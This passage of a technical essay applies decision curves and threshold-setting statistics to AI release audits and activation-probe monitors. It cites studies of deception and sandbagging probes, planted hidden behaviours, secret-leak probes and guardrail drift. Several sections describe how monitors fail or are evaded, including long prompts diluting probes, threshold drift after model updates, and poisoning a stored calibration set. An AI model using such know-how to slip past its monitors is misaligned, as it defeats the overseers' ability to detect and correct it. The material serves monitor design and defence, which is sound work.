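A decision curve plots the last three columns against the first. The line for always releasing is flat at zero. The line for always halting starts at the base rate, crosses zero where p equals the base rate, and then drops steeply. The audit's line starts lower, at 0.016, because of its four misses, but it falls much more slowly.

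At p = 1%, the audit is the best of the three. At 0.1%, always halting is best because the audit's four misses outweigh the 931 false halts it avoids. At 25%, releasing everything is best because three false halts are as bad as one miss, so the audit's 49 false halts slightly outweigh its 16 catches.

If a developer halts by default, a more natural measure is the net number of false halts the audit avoids. Per model, this equals the audit's net benefit minus that of always halting, multiplied by the cost ratio. At p = 1% it is (0.0155 − 0.0101) × 99, or 0.535. Following the audit is therefore as good as halting every misaligned model and sparing 535 sound ones per 1,000 models audited. Vickers and colleagues recommend this measure when the usual practice is to intervene in every case.

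### The range in which an audit can change the decision

The audit's line crosses zero where p/(1 − p) = 16/49, so p = 16/65, or 24.6%, which is the probability that a model is misaligned after an alarm. It crosses the line for always halting where p/(1 − p) = 4/931, so p = 4/935, or 0.43%, which is the probability that a model is misaligned after a pass.

This must be so, because the audit beats always releasing only if the models it flags are risky enough to halt, and it beats always halting only if the models it passes are safe enough to release. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, proves both conditions for any test and threshold, using the formula

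net benefit = alarm rate × (precision − p) / (1 − p).

For MODELS at p = 1%, this gives 0.065 × (0.246 − 0.01)/0.99, which is again 0.0155.

The audit's result affects what the developer should do only when p is between 0.43% and 24.6%. At lower values of p, even a model that passes is too risky to release, and at higher values, even a flagged model is safe enough. The audit is most useful at p = 2%, the base rate, where the two default policies are equally good.

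Some medical tests are useful only at thresholds that hardly anyone holds. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, describe a comparison of two models for predicting prostate cancer, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the higher AUC was somewhat miscalibrated, so the usual measures left it unclear which model to use, or whether to use either. The decision curve showed that neither had a higher net benefit than a biopsy for every man with a raised blood marker unless the threshold probability p was above 30%. Few men would accept a 30% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

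Pauker and Kassirer had already derived two limits for testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). With the harms and benefits fixed, a doctor should test only patients whose prior probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. For the MODELS audit at p = 1%, these thresholds are the base-rate limits found earlier, 0.06% and 4.6%. A decision curve holds the base rate fixed and varies p, while Pauker and Kassirer did the reverse. A developer who is unsure of both the base rate and p needs both calculations.

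Their thresholds also account for the risks of the test itself, which narrow the range. A decision curve can do the same by subtracting a "test harm" from the net benefit. To estimate this harm, Vickers and colleagues ask how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case, then take the reciprocal. If a developer would audit at most 200 models to find one that is misaligned, the harm is 1/200, or 0.005. The audit's net benefit at p = 1% then falls to 0.0105, barely above that of always halting, and the range in which the audit is worth running shrinks to about 1–18%.

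### The always-halt argument

In MODELS, a developer who thinks releasing a misaligned model is more than 233 times as bad as halting a sound one should halt every model, whatever the audit finds. A ratio in the thousands is easy to defend if a release could cause a catastrophe, and at that ratio no audit of this accuracy can justify a release.

The argument is valid, and it shows how accurate an audit would need to be. With the FPR still at 5%, a pass would justify release at p = 0.1% only if the audit caught more than 95.3% of misaligned models, and at p = 0.01% only if it caught more than 99.5%. But several of the argument's assumptions are open to challenge.

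One assumption is that the audit's cutoff is fixed. Mungan objects to the same assumption in Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*. Many tests give a score, and the best cutoff depends on the probability of disease, so treating the test as yes or no makes testing look less useful than it is. If the audit's scores follow the equal-variance normal model, a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 5% implies an AUC of 0.96. A developer with p = 0.1% could lower the cutoff until the audit caught 99.3% of misaligned models and halted 49% of sound ones. The net benefit would be 0.0194, compared with 0.0190 for always halting, and the developer could release about half of the sound models.

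This reply depends on how the misaligned models that are hardest to detect score. Under detector A, 40% of misaligned models have the same score distribution as sound ones. However low the cutoff, a pass from A can't reduce the odds of misalignment below 40% of their initial value, so the probability in MODELS never falls below 0.81%. Even if only one misaligned model in ten scored like a sound one, the probability could not fall below 0.2%, and a developer with p = 0.1% would still have to halt everything. Detector B has no such floor because its lowest-scoring models are all sound, so a pass at a low enough cutoff would justify release at any p. Misaligned models that actively hide their aims are the most likely to look sound, so a developer should hesitate to assume that an audit resembles B.

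This result also depends on the assumed base rate. If 0.2% of models are misaligned instead of 2%, always halting is best only at cost ratios above about 2,370. If 10% are misaligned, it is best at ratios above 43. Two people may therefore agree about the harm but disagree about whether to halt everything, only because they have different estimates of how common misalignment is.

The better policy also depends on how long the halt lasts. If a miss is as bad as a ten-year delay, as assumed earlier, a cost ratio of 233 corresponds to a halt of about 16 days. Always halting is better than following the audit only if the halt is shorter than that. Halting every model briefly makes sense only if the developer can use the time to find the misaligned ones, since otherwise it just postpones the harm.

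Someone who thinks a miss is much worse than a ten-year delay would set the limit at months or years instead of days. A permanent halt would make sense only if avoiding the release of one misaligned model were worth giving up hundreds of sound ones. Some people who fear human extinction would accept that, but they are arguing against building such models at all, and a somewhat better audit would not change their minds.

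### Two cutoffs from Gao's audit

There appears to be no published decision curve for a probe or a model audit. The published curves are clinical. For example, *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) includes one in which treating every patient was slightly better than using the model at thresholds below about 23%, because so many patients in the study had the heart defect.

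We can't calculate net benefit from the rates that Zhang and colleagues report for their deception probes, because one rate is per trajectory and the other is per turn. Gao uses the same unit for both rates and mentions that an operator could maximise benefits minus the costs of false alarms and of running the monitor. But Gao did not measure the cost of reviewing or blocking a request, and makes no claim about net usefulness in deployment.

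A reader can still calculate net benefit from Gao's rates by assuming a base rate and trying several values of p. The joint monitor for high-stakes inputs had an FPR of 0.66% and a TPR of 64.2% at its strict cutoff, and an FPR of 2.32% and a TPR of 74.2% at its looser one. The table assumes that one input in 1,000 is high-stakes and gives the net benefit per million inputs.

| Threshold probability | Flag everything | Looser cutoff | Strict cutoff |
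|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 900 | 739 | 642 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 719 | 636 |
| 1% | −9,091 | 508 | 576 |
| 5% | −51,579 | −478 | 295 |
| 10% | −110,000 | −1,834 | −90 |

The looser cutoff catches about 99 more positives per million than the strict one and raises about 16,600 more false alarms, or 167 for each extra catch. It is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 167 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to p below about 0.6%. The operator should flag everything if p is below 0.03% and nothing if p is above 8.9%.

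If a first-stage monitor's alarms only trigger a second automatic check, a p below 0.6% is plausible, and the looser cutoff is the natural choice. If each alarm blocked a user's request, most operators would probably want the stricter cutoff.

The choice of cutoff depends heavily on the assumed base rate. Half of the inputs in McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes test sets are positive. At that base rate, the looser cutoff would be better at any p below 86%, rather than only below 0.6%. A decision curve drawn from a balanced testbed without adjusting the base rate would therefore make the looser cutoff look better for nearly every operator.

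The switching point is also imprecise because it depends on five inputs. Gao's rates match two false alarms among 302 negatives at the strict cutoff and seven at the looser one. If the looser cutoff added three false alarms instead of five, the two cutoffs would be equally good at a cost ratio of 100. If it added eight, that ratio would be 266.

### Calibrated probabilities and an outside base rate

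The MODELS audit gives a yes or no, so its true positives and false alarms are the same at every p. When a detector outputs probabilities, a decision curve uses p as the cutoff, so a case counts as an alarm if its predicted probability is at least p. The curve therefore depends on how accurate the probabilities are, as well as on how they rank the cases. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every prediction by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

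A probe trained on balanced data has the opposite problem, because its outputs are too high where positives are rare. The next table shows the results of applying the normal-model detector with an AUC of 0.96 to MODELS, with and without the base-rate correction, assuming the detector is calibrated on a balanced testbed.

| Threshold probability | Always halt | Detector, uncorrected | Detector, corrected |
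|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0190 | 0.0191 | 0.0194 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0128 | 0.0171 |
| 25% | −0.3067 | −0.0500 | 0.0080 |

At p = 25% the uncorrected detector is much worse than releasing everything, although the same scores are useful after correction. Hoessly explains that overestimated risks push harmless cases over the cutoff until the precision of the flagged group falls below p. Underestimated risks leave too many positives among the cases that pass. Underestimation is more worrying for a developer whose p is below the base rate, because it can make following the detector worse than halting everything.

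The corrected column shows the highest net benefit that any cutoff on these scores could achieve. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest plotting this upper limit beside a detector's own curve. The gap between the two is the net benefit that the detector could gain from better calibrated probabilities, without any change to the ranking. If the gap is large for a probe, the developer should recalibrate it before training a new one.

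The correction requires a base rate from outside the testbed. Medical researchers have the same problem in case-control studies, where they choose how many patients with and without the disease to recruit. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, adapt decision curves to such studies. Doctors can usually find the base rate in records of how common a disease is, but no such records exist for misaligned models. Developers can still draw a curve for each plausible base rate, as long as they label each one with its assumed rate.

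Some calibration error will remain even after correction. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) propose choosing the cutoff that minimises the worst-case regret over all predictors within a given calibration error. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best cutoff in hindsight. If the costs are unequal enough, this cutoff differs from p. In their example, the cost-based threshold is 5% and a patient's predicted risk is 4%. Treating the patient may still be safer, because underestimating the risk does much more harm than overestimating it.

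A simpler version of their idea applies to one model. Suppose the threshold p is 1% and a model that passed the audit has a predicted probability of 0.43%. If the true probability is zero, halting the model results in one false halt. If the true probability is q, releasing is worse than halting by 100q − 1 false halts on average. A rule that minimizes worst-case regret therefore halts the model only if q could exceed 2%. At such low thresholds, small calibration errors can change the decision. Under this rule, a developer who trusts the prediction to within one percentage point would release the model, but one who trusts it only to within two points would halt it.

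### Cost curves and the Brier score

Computer scientists developed cost curves for the same purpose. A cost curve plots expected loss, so lower is better. In the version that Millard and colleagues discuss, the horizontal axis is again p, and the curve uses the best cutoff at each value. A Brier curve is the variant that sets the cutoff equal to p, as a decision curve does. The two are related by

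net benefit = π − Brier loss / (2 × (1 − p)),

so at any one p they favour the same detector.

Decision curves and Brier curves differ in how values at different thresholds compare. In a decision curve, a caught positive is worth 1 at every threshold p, while in a Brier curve the losses from one miss and one false alarm always add up to 2. Between p = 1% and p = 10%, the net benefit of the MODELS audit falls by about a third and its Brier loss nearly doubles, from 0.0089 to 0.0170. Neither change means that the audit is less useful to someone with a 10% threshold than to someone with a 1% threshold, because the two may also disagree about how bad a miss is in absolute terms. Millard and colleagues therefore warn against comparing or adding up values across thresholds without a reason to accept one of these assumptions.

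The area under a Brier curve is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative). Flores and colleagues explain that using this score amounts to averaging the loss over all values of p with equal weight. The area under a decision curve has no such meaning, because net benefit can fall without limit as p approaches 100%.

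The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which suits release decisions badly. If the MODELS audit reports 1 for an alarm and 0 for a pass, its Brier score is 0.053, because 53 of its 1,000 answers are wrong. Reporting 0 for every model gets a better score, 0.020, even though anyone with a threshold between 0.43% and 24.6% should prefer the audit. This happens because three quarters of the score's weight is on thresholds above 24.6%, where the audit's false halts outweigh its catches. If the audit instead reported 24.6% for an alarm and 0.43% for a pass, it would score 0.0160, better than the 0.0196 from reporting the base rate every time. The Brier score therefore improves when the audit reports good probabilities, but it is a poor way to judge the audit's yes-or-no decisions.

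Assel and colleagues criticised the Brier score in 2017 for including thresholds that no doctor would hold. Flores and colleagues reply that the average can be limited to a plausible range. If a developer considers thresholds from 0.1% to 10% equally likely, the average Brier loss is 0.013 for following the audit, 0.038 for always releasing and 0.099 for always halting. If the weight is instead spread evenly over the log-odds of the threshold, the range from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as that from 1% to 10%, and the losses are 0.010, 0.039 and 0.043 in the same order. Following the audit has the lowest loss under both weightings, but always halting is only slightly worse than always releasing under the second.

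Cross-entropy, TrojAI's original metric, amounts to averaging over all thresholds with equal weight on the log-odds. It therefore gives more weight than the Brier score to very low thresholds, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. This is a point in favour of using cross-entropy for release decisions, although TrojAI demoted it.

### Very low thresholds and few test cases

As p approaches zero, the false-alarm term disappears, and the comparison with always halting depends only on misses. A good audit produces few misses, so there is little evidence for making this comparison.

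In 2023, Vickers and colleagues calculated how much data a significance test of net benefit would need. Their hypothetical cancer model had an AUC of 0.76 and nearly perfect calibration in 600 patients. At a threshold of p = 10%, its net benefit was 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone, a difference equivalent to avoiding nine biopsies per 100 patients. Showing this difference at the conventional significance level would take four or five times as many patients. At p = 7.5% it would take about 12,000, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably not be enough. Tests of misaligned models use much smaller samples and much lower thresholds.

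They conclude that people who must decide now should choose the option with the highest expected value, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. A traveller who has caught the train 70% of the time with one bus route and 67% with another should take the first, even if the difference could be due to chance. Uncertainty is a reason to collect more data for future decisions.

In *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, Cruz and Korthauer (2023) calculate the probability that a test is useful, meaning that its true net benefit is higher than that of both default policies. They note that replacing an established practice too early can cause losses that can't be recovered, so a cautious decision-maker might wait for stronger evidence.

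For example, suppose the base rate is known to be 2%, and an audit caught 16 of 20 misaligned models in a testbed and wrongly flagged about 5% of sound ones. If every TPR was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the audit is useful is about 99% at p = 1% but only 56% at p = 0.5%. Using just the point estimates, it is useful at both.

The cautious view fits releases better than halts, because a developer can lift a halt but may be unable to undo a release. However, the cost ratio should already include the harm from an irreversible release. A developer who sets p at 0.1% for that reason and also demands a significant result before releasing counts the same concern twice. Waiting has a separate advantage if it will produce evidence, and that advantage depends on how likely the evidence is to change the decision.

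Tuning a detector and drawing its curve on the same data also makes the curve look too good. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues correct for this with repeated cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set (*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, 2008).

### A single release

Net benefit is relevant to a single release, even though it is an average over many cases and a developer may audit only five models a year. The rule behind it compares the threshold probability p with the probability that the model is misaligned, and that comparison doesn't depend on how many models the developer audits.

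A bank can offset one bad loan with the profit from others, but a developer, or the world, might not recover from one very bad release. The developer should therefore count everything that would be lost as part of the cost of a miss, which lowers p. It may also be unclear which models to take the base rate from, since a model more capable than any before it might be more or less likely to be misaligned than earlier ones.

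### Disagreement over p

Vickers and colleagues argue that no one can use a test without some idea of p. A predicted risk of 40% can't guide a decision if nobody can say whether that is high or low. They recommend agreeing on a plausible range for p instead of a single value. For example, they consider it unreasonable to require a risk above 20% before doing a prostate biopsy.

People can often decide whether to follow an audit knowing only a range for how much worse a miss is than a false halt. In MODELS, a developer who thinks a miss is five times as bad and a regulator who thinks it is 200 times as bad should both follow the audit. A critic who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad should not follow it, because at a base rate of 2% even the models that pass are too risky by that standard. The critic could accept a release only after a more sensitive audit, or on evidence that misalignment is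 rarer than 2%.

It would help if the parties stated their thresholds before seeing the audit's results. Otherwise a company that wants to release a flagged model could choose a p just above 24.6%, and if the model had passed, an opponent of the release could choose one just below 0.43%.

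## Setting a threshold from limited data

Once a developer has chosen a threshold probability or a maximum FPR, someone has to turn it into a score on the detector's own scale, using however many labelled cases there are. Gao separates three things that can go wrong:

- There may be too few negatives to know which threshold keeps the FPR under the limit.
- The positives may not score above that threshold.
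- The threshold may stop working on new data.

More negatives will fix a shortage of negatives, but they won't help a detector that scores positives too low or meets unfamiliar inputs.

### How many negatives a threshold needs

The obvious method, setting the threshold so that at most 5% of negatives held out of training exceed it, can give a true FPR above 5%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) shows this by simulation. With 59 negatives, for example, two may score above the threshold, and the true FPR then exceeds 5% about 43% of the time. This happens because the sample can happen to contain few high-scoring negatives, which makes the threshold too low.

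They address such bad luck by calculating its exact probability from the ranks of the scores. In the simplest case, the threshold is the highest score among m held-out negatives, so only a higher score raises an alarm.

1. Picture the scores of all the negatives the detector will ever meet, and mark the score that exactly 5% of them exceed. Nobody knows where this mark is, but any threshold at or above it has an FPR of at most 5%.
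2. The threshold is below the mark only if all m held-out negatives score below it.
3. Each negative scores below the mark with probability 0.95. If the negatives are independent, all m of them do so with probability 0.95^m.
4. A developer who wants to be 95% confident in the threshold needs 0.95^m to be at most 0.05, which requires at least 59 negatives.

If α is the maximum FPR and δ is the accepted chance of failure, the condition is (1 − α)^m ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

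m ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α).

| Maximum FPR | Negatives needed, 95% confidence | Negatives needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the minimum number of negatives needed to guarantee a maximum FPR is roughly 3 divided by that FPR. With fewer negatives, no threshold set at one of their scores can guarantee the limit. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if a threshold set at the highest negative score can't guarantee it, a lower one can't either. For the stricter threshold in TRAFFIC, the minimum is 29,956 harmless transcripts, which an operator could easily find.

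A developer with only the minimum of 59 negatives will miss more positives than necessary, because a threshold above all 59 has an average FPR of 1 in 60, or 1.7%, about a third of the 5% allowed. With more negatives, the threshold can drop to the second-highest score or lower. A threshold at the r-th highest of m negative scores is too low only if fewer than r of them exceed the score that would give an FPR of exactly 5%. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this. The table applies this calculation to a 5% limit at 95% confidence. The last column is for the normal-model detector with an AUC of 0.95.

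| Held-out negatives | Negatives allowed above the threshold | Average FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 58% |
| 93 | 1 | 2.1% | 62% |
| 181 | 4 | 2.7% | 66% |
| 372 | 11 | 3.2% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 5% of them | 5.0% | 75% |

Gao had 69 negatives for calibrating the monitors of high-stakes inputs, so at the 5% budget the threshold had to be the highest score among them. This cautious threshold made the monitors miss some high-stakes inputs they would otherwise have detected.

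The guarantee holds only if the negatives are independent and come from the same population as the cases in deployment. It covers only a single threshold and the population as a whole. Gao warns that it doesn't extend to each group of users separately, or to a series of redeployments.

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested whether monitors notice that an ordinary kitchen task has a harmful purpose, such as turning on a stove to burn a cat. One monitor was a probe on the activations of the model controlling the robot, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless instructions. Supporting a 1% limit takes 299 negatives, but they had only 40 to 47 for each threshold. Even a threshold above all 47 scores supports an FPR limit of only 6.2%, and the highest-scoring instruction alone determines where that threshold falls. One threshold for a probe on a related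 vision-language model was so low that the probe flagged 6 of the 10 harmless instructions for the task under test. Karne and Balaji call the probes' detection rates "indicative only".

A similar problem arose in tests of guards that screen the text of an instruction. Each guard's threshold was reset so that the guard flagged one of 71 harmless robot instructions. At that threshold, when requests stated the danger as a fact, the robot completed the task with no flag from one guard, Qwen3Guard, in 85% of runs. Allowing the guard to flag two of the 71 lowered this to 19%. The 95% interval for the 85% figure runs from 5% to 98%, so the figure is almost no evidence of how good the guard is.

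### Sound models as negatives

When a detector scores whole models, each sound model counts as one negative. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that an audit halts at most 5% of sound models needs 59 independent sound models that were not used to build the audit. At five releases a year, collecting them would take about 12 years, and the developer would have to be sure that all of them were sound.

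| Independent sound models | Lowest FPR limit they can support |
|---|---|
| 3, as in the sandbagging exercise | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 48, as in *LoRA as Oracle* | 6.1% |
| 59 | 5.0% |

AuditBench can't be used as it stands to measure an FPR, because all 56 of its models have planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often the untrained base model showed each behaviour, but the success rates they report for their AI auditor come from the models with planted behaviours. The auditor must also end each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, so it would name ten faults even in a sound model. Measuring an FPR would require sound models in the benchmark and an auditor that outputs a confidence score that something is wrong.

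Sound models would be fairly easy to add. To plant a behaviour by example, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Training another model on only the ordinary conversations would produce a matching sound model.

But 59 such models would not be independent negatives. All 56 AuditBench models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with a small set of extra trained weights, so a quirk of Llama that affects the detector's score is likely to affect all of them. Suppose that for one in ten base models, a detector raises a false alarm on every sound model built from it, and that the detector raises no other false alarms. Its FPR across base models is 10%. The chance of seeing no false alarms in a test on 59 sound models is 0.2% if each has a different base, but 90% if they all share one.

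If a company will audit only models derived from one base model, other models derived from it are adequate negatives, but they provide little evidence about the next base model.

The formula also works for a cap on the miss rate, which suits release decisions better. The developer sets the threshold just below the lowest score among the misaligned models, and 59 independent misaligned models support a miss rate of at most 5%. AuditBench's 56 models would support a limit of 5.2% if they were independent, but they contain only 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways. Counting each behaviour as one case raises the limit to 19%. The auditor's success also depended heavily on how a behaviour was planted. With its best tool, it identified over 80% of the behaviours planted by training on documents that described them, but the same tool helped much less with behaviours planted by example. A miss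 rate measured on one kind of planted fault may therefore be wrong for another, and real misalignment may differ from both.

### Calibrating on calls or on episodes

A threshold also has to match the unit the operator acts on. The false alarm rate per step of an agent's run isn't enough to work out the rate for the whole run. If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a run of ten steps has about a 40% chance of at least one. Real steps are rarely independent, and Gao notes that the rate for the whole run could then be anywhere from 5%, if the same runs raise a false alarm at every step, to 50%, if no run raises more than one.

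The solution is to give each run one score, usually its highest step score, and set the threshold from those scores. This accounts for any dependence between steps, and 59 harmless runs are enough for a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. One AI agent, running on Qwen3-32B, held a secret, such as a password-like token, that its operator had told it never to share. Another agent kept asking for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first agent often refused for a while and then revealed it. Before each call to the model, a probe scored the activations at the last token of the input to predict whether the reply would leak the secret.

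Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in control episodes, where the other agent never asked for the secret. In the test episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. But those episodes had a median of 23 calls, and 59% of them had at least one false alarm. If the errors had been independent, about 69% of the episodes would have had one.

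This threshold might be fine if an alarm only sends one call to a reviewer. If an alarm stops the agent, the operator needs a threshold at which few harmless episodes raise any alarm. When Raghav set the threshold so that about one in twenty harmless episodes raised an alarm, the probe caught only 10 of the 38 leaking episodes (26%). "82% detection at a 5% false alarm rate" is therefore misleading to anyone who wants to use the probe to stop agents.

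Even the 26% is optimistic, because Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off. A threshold set on the training episodes flagged 29% of harmless test episodes instead of 5%. The probe had been fitted to the training episodes, so it probably scored harmless episodes lower there than it would on new data. The test set also had only 51 harmless episodes, eight too few to guarantee a 5% limit even if Raghav had set them aside for setting the threshold.

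Gao found a similar effect when varying the number of attempts an agent could make at each AgentDojo task. At the 5% budget, a monitor using only visible information caught 36% of positive cases when the agent had one attempt and 5% when it had ten. The comparison is rough because one setting had 14 positive cases and the other had 38.

Counting whole tasks instead of steps can also show how little data there is. In another of Gao's tests, ST-WebAgentBench, a web agent carries out office tasks in customer-management software, and the monitor predicts whether it will fail. The test runs supplied 2,237 scored steps, but many came from variants of the same task. Gao had only 23 independent negative tasks for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm budget. Although the monitor had an AUC of 0.874, Gao's procedure did not set a threshold at either budget. The monitor raises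 no false alarms without a threshold, but Gao rightly doesn't count this as a success.

### Positives below the threshold

A developer can set a valid threshold from plenty of negatives and still find that most positives score below it. In Gao's refusal task, the activation monitor had 372 negatives for calibration and caught 71.9% of positives at the 5% budget, short of the 80% Gao required in advance. Removing the safety margin, so that 5% of the calibration negatives exceeded the threshold, raised this only to 74.8%. Too many positives scored no higher than the top few percent of negatives, and more calibration data would not have changed that. A shortage of negatives was part of the problem at the 10% budget, where removing the margin raised the TPR from 77.8% to 81.3%, with a test FPR of 11.4%.

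Improving the ranking requires a better detector, which is hard to train when real positives are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positives to detect spam and dishonest answers. For spam, they compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on 1,750 negatives. The extra negatives raised the TPR at a 1% FPR by 9.3 percentage points on average for the five best probes. For dishonest answers, where they had 340 negatives, the gain was 3.4 points. But when they applied the spam probes to text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives lowered the TPR by 3.1 points.

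They also had a language model write additional positives. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but increasing them ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned the language model's style.

These results are encouraging for training, but a developer with ten real positives also has to test the probe, and any positive used for training can't be used for testing. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure the TPR because they had many more positives set aside for testing. If a probe catches all ten of ten independent test positives, the 95% lower limit on its TPR is 74%. If it catches all three of three, the limit is 37%. With so few positives, the developer may be able to guarantee the FPR but have little idea how many positives the alarm will catch.

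### The same threshold on new data

The clearest failure on new data in Gao's audit occurred on AgentDojo. Gao calibrated the monitor on 100 negative cases and set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which should have kept the FPR below 8.9% with 95% confidence. In the test, the monitor raised alarms on 14 of 75 negative cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of 14 or more alarms would have been about 0.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

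The agent, monitor and threshold stayed the same, but the test cases used different tasks from the calibration cases, which was enough to break the guarantee. Errors were also uneven across the simulated workplaces. At the 5% budget, the monitor that used visible information had an FPR of 2.7% overall but 14.3% in the Slack environment, where both of its false alarms occurred. The sample is small, but an operator who deployed this monitor mainly on Slack could not rely on the overall FPR.

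A threshold can also fail by missing more positives even as false alarms become rarer. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes using short prompts. At its threshold, the linear probe whose averaging dilutes long attacks missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Its false alarm rate on harmless prompts fell from 1.05% for short prompts to 0.5% for long ones, so tracking only false alarms would have suggested that the probe was improving.

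A separate threshold for long prompts would help only if long attacks still scored higher than long harmless prompts, and we can't tell from error rates at a single threshold whether they did. Kramár and colleagues changed the probes instead. Their attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Adding long prompts to its training data cut its misses on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much computing. Their rolling-average probe missed 3% of long attacks after training on short prompts, so better designs can avoid some of the extra computing.

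The wrong choice of negatives can make the FPR look much too low. Raghav tested the leak probe on new episodes where the agent was allowed to share the secret. When the agent shared it right after looking it up, the probe flagged nearly every call, whether or not sharing was allowed. Flags on permitted calls are false alarms, and they could be common in a workplace where agents often share information legitimately. The control episodes contained no permitted sharing, so the FPR measured on them didn't include these false alarms.

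No threshold can help if a detector stops ranking positives above negatives on new data. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes that detect deceptive answers from Llama-3.3-70B. A later test ran the same answers through five smaller models and trained probes on one deception dataset at a time. Their average AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out dialogues from the same dataset, but 0.47 on the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-playing dialogues ranked sandbagging answers almost backwards, with AUCs between 0.16 and 0.27. Reversing the scores would help, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging answers to know that. The role-playing data are free-form conversations and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned the format. The smaller models were also reading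 text written by another model, so the result may not apply to a probe on the 70B model.

### Thresholds after a model update

Developers often update a model without changing the probe or its threshold. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, modified the models in twelve ways, and tested the same probes again. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases, compared with 43–54% for fine-tuning. Detection at low FPRs worsened more than the AUC did. For probes that detect high-stakes prompts, the median fall in AUC was 0.014, but the median fall in TPR at a 1% FPR was nearly 12 percentage points.

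Those TPRs describe the updated model at an FPR of 1% and don't show what happens if the operator keeps the old threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this for 16 updates of publicly available models, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. The FPR at least doubled after the update in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which in TRAFFIC would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons.

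An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged because the scores keep their order, but more harmless prompts then exceed the old threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the FPR from 1% to 15%. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores accounted for most of the changes in FPR they saw.

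This kind of drift is easy to detect and correct. The operator keeps a set of harmless prompts, runs them through the updated model and sets a new threshold from their scores, with no new labels. In the first phase of the study, this brought the FPR back to the target in all nine comparisons. Duan instead recommends mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, which restored the AUC in every case that needed it. But Shire and Kim tried two versions of this kind of repair, and one version left the FPR off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. An operator who uses this kind of repair should also reset the threshold.

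The stored prompts need protection from tampering. Shire and Kim replaced ten prompts in a set of 1,000 with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest. The threshold recalculated from this set flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts. A threshold set for a 1% FPR lies near the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, so ten planted prompts can push it above almost all other scores. Shire and Kim also found that someone who controls the update itself can sometimes hide one category of harm from the probe without noticeably changing the FPR or the AUC. They detected this using a set of labelled harmful prompts, so an operator should store some of those too.

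A threshold can adjust itself to live traffic, rising whenever alarms become too frequent. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that such a threshold adapts to slow, harmful change as well as to slow, harmless change. If attacks gradually became more common, the threshold would rise with them, and the alarm rate would stay exactly on target. Setting the threshold on a fixed set of trusted prompts avoids this, but the set will resemble real traffic less and less unless the operator refreshes it.

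Each release audit covers a new model. If the audit uses a probe trained on an earlier model, the developer should assume the right threshold has changed until a check shows otherwise.

### A procedure

Gao's audit followed fixed rules that a developer can adapt to either decision.

1. Fix the unit. Decide whether an alarm will stop a call, a whole trajectory or a release, and give each unit one score. State the maximum FPR, or the maximum miss rate for a release, and the lowest detection rate that would make the detector worth using.
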